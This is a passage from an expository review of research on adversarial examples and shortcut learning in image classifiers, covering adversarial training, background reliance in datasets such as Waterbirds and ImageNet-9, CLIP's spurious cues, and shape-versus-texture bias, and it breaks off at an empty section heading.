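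Researchers knew before 2013 that someone with access to a classifier, including an SVM, could mislead it with small, well-chosen changes. They were surprised that year by how small the changes to photographs could be, and that they defeated the most accurate image classifiers of the time. Measurements by Szegedy and colleagues suggested that depth was not the cause. It took an average change of 0.062 to make a linear classifier on MNIST pixels get every digit wrong, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. It took 0.1 and 0.14 for linear classifiers trained to have smaller weights, but these also made more mistakes on unaltered digits.

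### What is known about SIFT and HOG

Those linear classifiers worked on raw pixels, whereas the image recognition systems of the period first converted the pixels to SIFT or HOG descriptors. Both pool measurements over cells, which might obscure a faint pattern.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested whether images altered to mislead a neural network also mislead classifiers that use HOG features. The researchers altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, to mislead the convolutional network VGG16. They then computed HOG features from the altered images and passed them to several classifiers, including a linear SVM. Changes of at most 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel reduced accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. The single-step attack FGSM harmed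 the four conventional classifiers more than a stronger attack that takes many small steps, perhaps because the stronger attack fits VGG16 too closely.

Hsain and colleagues conclude that engineered features offer no protection. Their experiment shows that a pattern made for a network can survive the HOG calculation, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Even before the attack, the four conventional classifiers reached only 23% to 41% accuracy in cross-validation, while VGG16 reached 89%. The researchers also appear to have measured the drop in accuracy on altered copies of the training images, and a classifier that had partly memorised those images would lose accuracy after almost any change. However, an attack aimed directly at the HOG classifiers would probably have done more damage than one made for a different system.

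Hsain and colleagues also review earlier work in which Mohammed and colleagues directly attacked HOG classifiers for orthopaedic images and found them substantially vulnerable. Siddique and colleagues built a system that combines HOG and SIFT to tell cats from dogs. It classified 81% of images correctly under strong FGSM perturbations, compared with 70% for a VGG network, but it was a new design. The system in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks* (2023), which uses SIFT features and was also tested on adversarial images, was a new design too.

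No one seems to have made a like-for-like comparison of a standard SIFT or HOG system with a convolutional network. Such a study would take two systems with similar accuracy on the same photographs, compute a separate attack against each, and measure the smallest change that makes each one fail. Without it, nobody can say whether learned features made vision systems more or less vulnerable to adversarial examples.

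HOG may be vulnerable to small changes in pixel brightness because it divides the feature vector for each block of cells by that vector's length. Suppose that neighbouring pixels differ by one brightness step on a smooth wall and by 100 at the edge of a coat. Apart from the effect of a small constant in the divisor, the two can produce equally large values after this normalization. Someone who altered the wall by a step or two could therefore make HOG register almost any pattern of edges there. The same normalization allowed Vondrick and colleagues to recover an invisible wall and lamp post from a dark photograph.

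Dai and Gifford (2021) proved in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* that for any classifier of n by n pixel images, engineered or learned, a small change can alter the classifier's output for nearly every image in all classes but one. The total change needed, summed over all n² pixels, grows only in proportion to n, so the average change per pixel shrinks as images get larger. But the theorem covers all possible images, almost all of which look like random static, so it doesn't show how a classifier behaves on the tiny share that are photographs.

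### Training on labels that look wrong

For several years most explanations treated adversarial examples as flaws in the model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from real patterns in the data. They called a feature f useful if it goes with the correct label y (written as +1 or −1) on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

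A useful feature is also robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Suppose a feature averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and an invisible change to a picture can move it by 0.5. The feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can push the cat average to −0.2, close to the dog average. Normal training rewards only accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it does not penalize the classifier for using this feature.

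To find out whether real images contain useful features that aren't robust, they ran this experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network in the normal way.
2. Give every training image a new target class. In one version the target is random. In the other every class moves to a fixed different one, so that all cats become "deer", for instance.
3. Alter each image very slightly until the network from step 1 assigns it to the target class.
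4. Label the altered image with the target. To a person, the training set now consists of clear pictures with wrong labels.
5. Train a new network on this set, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on the normal test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
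|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, shifted targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The shifted version is the more demanding test because a network that learned from the visible content would label a cat as a deer and score close to zero. A network that scores 43.7% must have learned many of the patterns it uses from the invisible changes, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

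In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove such patterns. They took a network that had already been made robust by training on adversarial examples, and used it to build a new picture for each training image. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last layer of features matched those of the original image. A new network trained on these pictures in the normal way was considerably harder to fool. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

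They also compared five network designs. The designs that learned most from the shifted set were also fooled most often by adversarial changes made for another network. This fits the idea that adversarial changes that fool one network also fool others because the networks learn the same fragile patterns.

### Objections and replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment, and the dispute was about what the results meant. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reproduced the experiments on mislabelled images.

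Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the altered images contained faint traces of visible features. For example, an attack that pushes a dog towards "aeroplane" may turn the picture very slightly blue. He trained a linear classifier on the random-target set using only features that he could prove to be robust, and it scored 23.5% on normal test images. This is a minimum, since a more complex classifier might have found more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but the CIFAR-10 figure in the original paper is 63.3%. On the shifted set, the same method scored only 6.8%, which is below chance, so leakage can't explain the original result on that set.

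Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify images from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, until it got about 63% of CIFAR-10 right, and kept only the 18,768 training images it had misclassified, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A network trained only on these pictures then classified 91% of real digits correctly. He concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a process called distillation.

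In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. His attack pushed an image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping ten other networks' predictions correct. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with his examples, accuracy on the normal test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for standard ones.

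He also built a toy problem with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data.

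In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that fixing faults in models will not be enough as long as the data contain useful patterns that people can't see. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from useful patterns, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They accepted Wallace's description but saw it as support for their view, because distillation can pass on knowledge that works on normal images only if the first network relied on patterns that work there. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples are just as consistent with the first network's answers, yet a new network trained on them learns almost nothing.

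That last argument is strong and largely answers the objection from distillation. The reply's claim that networks trained on the shifted set rely more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones is less convincing. Nakkiran's repetition showed that networks can learn the invisible patterns, but they relied more on them only when he limited the change to each pixel. In that case, 40.4% of answers followed the shifted labels and 23.7% were correct. When he limited the overall size of the change instead, 27.3% followed the shifted labels and 33.2% were correct.

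### When an invisible pattern is a shortcut

The patterns in the shifted set count as shortcuts because they predict the label on an i.i.d. test and fail as soon as someone alters them. In the *Distill* discussion, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks likewise called them a special case of a familiar problem, models' reliance on superficial correlations. Nakkiran's examples don't count as shortcuts, because they exploit errors that never helped the network classify anything.

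Whether a fragile pattern is also a spurious cue depends on whether it belongs to the object. The fine structure of fur is part of a cat even if nobody can see it in a small picture, but a trace of image compression is not. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives evidence that fragile patterns do belong to objects, finding that they tend to be entangled with larger, meaningful ones. Goh showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) that a sound feature can also become fragile simply because a useless one is mixed into it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) gives evidence that fragile patterns do not belong to objects. It found them largely useless to networks that learned without labels, which makes them look more like a by-product of training on labels than a general property of the objects.

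Patterns that fail even without an attacker matter most in ordinary use. The factory inspection program that Kauffmann and colleagues studied relied on fine patterns that failed this way. But an adversarial example requires thousands of tiny changes that all push the model's output in the same direction, and ordinary blur or noise rarely produces such changes.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in the laboratory by searching for them with full access to a trained network. No product had failed, and no set of normal test photographs would have revealed the problem. Spam filters, by contrast, already had opponents trying to get past them.

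### Adversarial training, and the figures in 2026

The main defence is to train on adversarial examples. In its general form, training looks for network parameters θ that keep the error low even after the worst permitted change to each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network using FGSM to approximate the inner maximum, and its error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%. But the defended network was 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong, and the researchers measured its errors with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Stronger attacks fool networks trained this way more often, and many later defences also owed their good results to weak tests.

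Researchers now mostly measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and compare networks on RobustBench, a public ranking. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten ranked networks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Their listed robust accuracy ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%. The paper calls the best of them, from 2023, the state of the art, but Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reported about 74% in 2024, and Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised that to about 75% the same year. *VanillaBench* (2026) collected 98 robust networks for this test from RobustBench, none published after 2024, so progress on the ranking appears to have slowed.

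For comparison, an undefended network classifies about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and almost none under such an attack. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny and belong to only ten classes. Robust accuracy falls quickly when the attacker may change the images more. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the robust accuracy of a small network with standard adversarial training fell from 47% at the smallest of four allowed changes to 11% at the largest.

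Robust networks are usually less accurate on normal images, the subject of *VanillaBench*, and can do worse under natural disturbances. Dong Yin and colleagues found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Training against one kind of change therefore doesn't make a network reliable in general.

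Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) follows up on the outcome of the *Distill* debate and separates examples that use fragile but predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular trained network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues mathematically that vulnerability to adversarial examples is typical of convolutional networks.

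*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. The set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class includes many that look like nothing to a person, and it extends in far more independent directions than the set of images people would accept. A set with that many dimensions passes close to almost any picture, so a photograph of a cat almost always has an input nearby that the network labels "ostrich". David Stutz and colleagues had earlier found adversarial examples among realistic images, contrary to an older theory that networks fail only on inputs unlike any real image. The geometric explanation allows for both realistic and unrealistic adversarial examples, and it implies that networks will become robust only if training can reduce the number of dimensions.

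## Recognition by background, 2016 to the present

An image's background changes whenever a camera moves or an animal walks somewhere unusual, whereas an adversarial example has to be computed. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately built a classifier that depended on snow, but from 2018, researchers measured how much networks trained on ordinary image collections depend on an object's surroundings.

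### Camera traps at familiar and new sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

To measure the effect, they turned to camera traps, cameras that biologists leave fixed in one place and that heat or movement triggers. No photographer frames the picture, and the background at each site hardly changes. Their dataset has 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. Keeping to one region meant that the species stayed the same from site to site. They divided the images as follows:

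- Ten familiar sites. The network trained on 13,553 images taken on even days, and the researchers tested it on 15,827 images taken on odd days.
- Ten new sites, which supplied no training images. Nine of them provided 23,275 test images, and the tenth helped the researchers decide when to stop training.

The network was Inception-v3, a CNN that had already trained on ImageNet. These are its error rates in per cent, leaving out pictures without animals:

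| What the network classified | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06 | 41.04 |
| Box cropped around the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 |
| Cropped box, counting the best frame of each sequence | 5.52 | 12.06 |

Errors more than doubled at new sites in every row. Cropping the images to the animal's bounding box removed most of the scenery and about halved the errors at new and familiar sites alike, so background can't fully explain the gap between them. Lighting, camera type, viewing angle and distance also differ from site to site, and they affect how the animal looks inside the box. But each site had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised the site could narrow down the species using little information from the animal itself.

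Adding more training images from the same sites did little to improve accuracy at new ones. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each familiar site, accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. They estimated that it would take 10,000 examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new sites that 500 gave at familiar ones.

Finding animals transferred to new sites much better than naming them. A detector that only had to box any animal fell from a mean average precision of about 77 at familiar sites to about 71 at new ones. It scored about 85 at both familiar and new sites when only the most confident detection from each sequence of frames was used. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) used this difference to handle new regions. A general detector first finds the animals,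 and biologists then label a small set of local pictures to train a classifier for the region. Researchers still use the 2018 images to test such transfer. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with photographs from the Serengeti to compare two continents.

### Separating objects from backgrounds in ImageNet-9

A new site changes many things at once. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, changed only the background, by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto others. They credit Zhuotun Zhu, Lingxi Xie and Alan Yuille with an earlier test in 2017, in which AlexNet could classify some pictures with the object blacked out. But a large black rectangle is itself an unusual thing for a network to see, so Xiao and colleagues built a fuller set of images, called ImageNet-9:

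1. Group ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.
2. To get a background alone, remove the box that contains the object and fill the hole by repeating a strip of the surrounding scenery. The researchers avoided neural networks for this step, because one that had seen many insects on flowers might paint an insect into the hole.
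3. To get an object alone, trace its outline with GrabCut, a standard program for separating foreground from background.
4. Paste the object onto a background from another image of the same class, from an image of a random class, or from the next class on the list.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN. One was trained on an enlarged set of images from the nine classes, and the other on all of ImageNet.

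| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Background alone | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6 | 76.3 |

Networks trained only on backgrounds scored roughly 40–50%, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contain information about the class. A little of this accuracy comes from the method, since the filled hole reveals the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects still classified about 23% of the background images correctly.

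The third row is the baseline for the fourth because pasting leaves rough edges, which lowered the first network's accuracy by 6.4 points even when the background suited the object. Only the further drop from 89.9% to 75.6%, or 14.3 points, measures the effect of a background from the wrong class. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, the same drop is 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's more detailed classes or larger number of images explained the smaller drop, but neither had more than a small effect.

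Backgrounds chosen to mislead the network cause far more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This figure is a worst case, since one success among the many backgrounds tried was enough for an object to count. But some backgrounds worked on a large share of objects. The most effective insect background, without any insect in it, made the network classify 52% of objects from other classes as insects.

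More accurate networks lost less accuracy when backgrounds were swapped. Among five networks trained on the nine classes, the least accurate lost 22.0 percentage points and the most accurate lost 13.0. The more accurate networks also scored slightly higher on backgrounds alone, 45.7% compared with 41.5%. They had learned more about backgrounds but still more about objects, so a wrong background caused fewer errors.

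Training on objects with random backgrounds reduced the dependence on backgrounds much further. It raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds by 17.3 points and cut accuracy on backgrounds alone to 15%. It also lowered accuracy on the original photographs. Zhang and colleagues had found no such drop when they shuffled the backgrounds of their SIFT classifier's training images. Some of the drop probably comes from the rough edges around the pasted objects, because a network trained on pasted pictures gets less training on intact ones.

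Adversarial training did not reduce the dependence on backgrounds. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reached a similar result by comparing 89 models on pictures that show a class's spurious cues strongly and pictures that barely show them. Adversarially trained networks were the least robust for their level of accuracy. Different models also tended to lose accuracy on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that the losses come more from the training data, which many of the models share, than from the design of any one network.

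### ObjectNet

A network might do badly on pasted pictures simply because they look artificial. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) instead collected real photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. For example, a chair might lie on its side on a bed. Performance on *ObjectNet* was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks.

This drop combines several effects. Random backgrounds remove the link between scenery and class, which hurts a network that relied on it. But a network that never used the background could also fail on a chair lying on its side because ImageNet has few such pictures, and that failure would come from missing examples rather than a shortcut. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that the objects also vary more in size, contrast and occlusion than ImageNet's.

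The scoring may add to the drop. ImageNet photographs often show one isolated object, while many ObjectNet photographs show several. The reanalysis *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for running recognition models on whole cluttered scenes instead of the box around each object. If a photograph labelled "teapot" shows a teapot on a table, a network that correctly answers "table" gets no credit. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) therefore recommends labelling every object in the pictures and accepting more than one answer. To measure how much of the drop is due to background, researchers would need to photograph the same objects repeatedly, changing only the background.

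### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which they controlled exactly how often background and class agree. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of the sea or a lake, or of bamboo or broadleaf forest. The network has to tell waterbirds such as gulls and puffins from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the background one would expect. There are 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land, and the other counts follow approximately from the 95% rule:

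| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but none in the two small groups. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the images, so a network could misclassify all of them and still average 98.8%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. In their validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that there are enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. When they compute average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set.

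With standard settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. After one pass through the training images, its average accuracy was 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. At that stage it behaved almost like the rule that uses only the background.

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images, and 56 images barely affect that average. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the error of the worst group:

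minimise over the network's parameters θ the largest, over groups g, of [ average loss(θ, x, y) for images in g ]

The program keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Take a training image and compute the network's loss on it.
2. Increase the weight of that image's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, with a step in proportion to the group's weight.

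On its own, this may change little. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 exceptions, and then no group has any training error left to reduce. On a second dataset, which asks for the hair colour of celebrities, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. The method became effective when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping early. These are the Waterbirds results after they had tuned each method, in per cent:

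| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Each group sampled equally often | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Showing the network each group equally often is simpler than group DRO and achieves most of the gain. On a text task in the same paper, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO helped. Both methods require someone to have identified the misleading cue and labelled the training images by group. The researchers also chose their settings using the balanced validation set, which a developer with only skewed data would not have. The group labels can be imperfect, though. In the celebrity pictures, the misleading cue was the person's sex. When the researchers replaced the labels for sex with labels for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was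 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

### Models trained on captions

In Waterbirds, the researchers created the link between background and class. OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, having trained it to match images with captions using 400 million pairs from the web. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a flamingo" and selecting the best match, so it needs no training on the test's own classes.

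*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water. CLIP probably learned to associate birds with these backgrounds from web photographs, since it had not trained on the artificial 95% split. Pasting can't explain the pattern, because the birds in all four groups are pasted. Land isn't a harder background in general either, since landbirds did better there.

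Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the usual tests of background dependence suited ImageNet networks and might miss what CLIP had learned. They built the CounterAnimal dataset from unaltered photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled each photograph's background by hand, then ran a small CLIP model on the photographs. Where the model's accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the "hard" group. The dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

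The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the 21 CLIP models in the main comparison. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are web collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images, and DataComp-1B is a more carefully filtered collection. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error on hard photographs divided by the error on easy ones.

| Model and training images | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of errors |
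|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (small), LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 (large), LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 (large), LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 (large), DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest), LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered images reduce the dependence on backgrounds, while more images alone do not. This holds if the dependence is measured as the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the easy photographs to the hard ones. But better models make fewer errors on both groups. Across all 21 models, the error rate on the hard photographs is between 1.5 and 2.1 times that on the easy ones, and this ratio does not tend to fall as accuracy rises. The same figures therefore also support the view that better models recognise animals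 better in both groups but still err about twice as often on the hard photographs.

Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP did. This is weak evidence of which kind of model depends more on backgrounds in general because, as they acknowledge, they selected the photographs based on CLIP's failures. A model with different weaknesses will do better on them.

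Later work disputes whether backgrounds alone cause the drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to cut out each animal and put it on plain grey. If backgrounds caused the drop, it should have nearly disappeared, but it only shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. They infer that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons too. Their second test, with a model called AlphaCLIP, left a gap of 15.2 points out of 17.0, but it is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP only receives a hint about where the animal is and still sees the background. The grey test is also imperfect, since the segmentation program may cut out camouflaged animals less accurately. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues more broadly that accuracy alone doesn't prove whether a model used the object or the background.

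On Waterbirds, where researchers had deliberately linked bird type to background, the same grey backgrounds raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%. Most of the errors in that group were therefore due to the background. Rubinstein and colleagues used the correct answer to choose which cut-out to classify, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a finished program would achieve. When the program chose without the answer, worst-group accuracy rose only to 86.8%.

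*From What to How* (2025) looked for other weaknesses and found that CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers did. It had more trouble with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture. Larger versions did better on all of these. Researchers still use photographs from CounterAnimal for stricter tests. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains classifiers on pairs of similar animals with separate backgrounds, such as ptarmigans only on snow and prairie chickens only on grass, and then tests them with the backgrounds swapped. These measurements all concern CLIP and closely related models, and they don't carry over directly to the much larger multimodal systems of 2026.

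### When context is good evidence

Using the background is not necessarily a fault. Polar bears do live on snow, and Parikh and Zitnick's experiments showed that people use surroundings too. Xiao and colleagues call reliance on background "a nuanced question", since the background may be necessary when the object is unclear. They still think networks rely on it more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures without it. They infer this from the pictures, and testing people on the images with swapped backgrounds would give better evidence.

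Probability theory gives a standard for how much weight context deserves. If the look of the bird and the choice of background are independent within each class, as in Waterbirds, then

odds of a waterbird = prior odds × evidence from the bird × evidence from the background

Used correctly, context changes the answer only when the bird itself is hard to identify. Each piece of evidence can be expressed as a ratio of how often it would appear with a waterbird to how often it would appear with a landbird. In the Waterbirds training set, the ratio for a land background is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. If a blurred bird's appearance is 5 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird, multiplying the two ratios and ignoring the prior odds gives odds of 5/19 for "waterbird", so "landbird" is the better guess. If the bird is sharp and its appearance is 1,000 times as likely for a waterbird, the odds are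 still about 53 to 1 in favour of "waterbird", despite the land background.

The ordinary network did not meet this standard. It classified only 63.7% of its worst group correctly, while a network of the same design reached 91.4% after group DRO, so most of those birds must have been clear enough to recognise. Some of the difference was a sensible trade, because the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall as long as 95% of birds appear where one expects them, averaging 97.0% against 93.5%. In the balanced test set, however, each background has a ratio of 1, so giving it any weight can only do harm.

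Context is therefore useful if its link with the class still holds where people will use the system, and if a clearly visible object can overrule it. Otherwise, it is a shortcut. The second condition is easier to test, by changing the background behind a sharp object and checking that the answer stays the same. Whether the first holds depends on where the system is used. At a camera site where biologists have photographed hundreds of bobcats, a blurred cat is probably another bobcat, as a biologist would also guess. At a new site, that guess may be wrong. Even at the old site, relying on past sightings makes it harder to recognize a species that has never appeared there before, which biologists would particularly want to know about.

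## The dispute over texture and shape since 2018

Besides the background, a classifier can use several cues from the object itself. A cat's outline and fur nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so an i.i.d. test can't show which one the classifier uses.

Until about 2018, most researchers assumed that convolutional networks relied on shape. They thought early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton described networks this way in a 2015 review. Jonas Kubilius and colleagues supported the idea in 2016, when they found that networks could classify about 40% of plain silhouettes. But Leon Gatys and colleagues showed that networks could still classify pictures whose overall shape had been destroyed, and Pedro Ballester and Ricardo de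 Araújo found that networks did poorly on sketches, which keep the shape and leave out the texture.

### Silhouettes with the wrong surface

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture by filling each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of something else. Half the silhouettes were of animals and half were of manufactured objects. One picture had the outline of a teapot and the dimples of a golf ball. They gave the pictures to VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

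The network usually recognised neither object. Its top answer matched the shape in 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture in 4. The correct shape ranked 209th on average, although people in pilot tests named the shapes easily. When Baker and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the shape and texture labels, texture scored higher in 23 pictures and shape in 17, a difference that chance would often produce. The kind of object mattered more, with shape scoring higher for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

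*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, summarises this experiment as showing that networks rely on texture when the cues conflict. The figures hardly support that, except for animals. The group's other 2018 experiments are more informative about shape. Networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings. Disrupting the overall shape of objects while keeping their local features cut people's accuracy to 28% but left the networks' answers unchanged. People easily recognised objects with small changes along the contour, but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks use short stretches of contour but have no access to the shape of the whole object.

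### Cue-conflict images

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, wanted more natural-looking images in which shape and texture conflict. A cue-conflict image has the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. For 16 everyday categories, they collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. For objects such as bottles, which have no distinctive surface, the texture was a picture full of bottles. They kept only pictures that four well-known networks all classified correctly.

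They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that Gatys and colleagues had developed. It works as follows:

1. Run the object photograph through a trained CNN and record the responses in its layers. Let Fᵢₚ be the response of filter i at position p.
2. Run the texture picture through the same network. For each pair of filters i and j, compute Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢₚ Fⱼₚ. The sum covers all positions, so G records which responses occur together but not where.
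3. Adjust the pixels of a new picture, step by step, until its responses are close to the object's and its sums are close to the texture's.

Matching the responses position by position keeps the contours of the object in place. The sums over positions discard where features occur, as a bag of visual words does.

Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape and texture, which gives 1,280. In 80 of them, both cues came from the same category, so 1,200 images count towards the result. If a classifier gives the shape category for nₛ of them and the texture category for nₜ, then

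shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither cue. For example, a network that gives 100 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 800 others has a shape bias of 25%.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions stressed that no answer was right or wrong. The people had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). The researchers told another ten people to ignore shape and go by texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias.

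The networks' texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures, much as Baker's group had done. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how researchers make the images.

### Training on painted photographs

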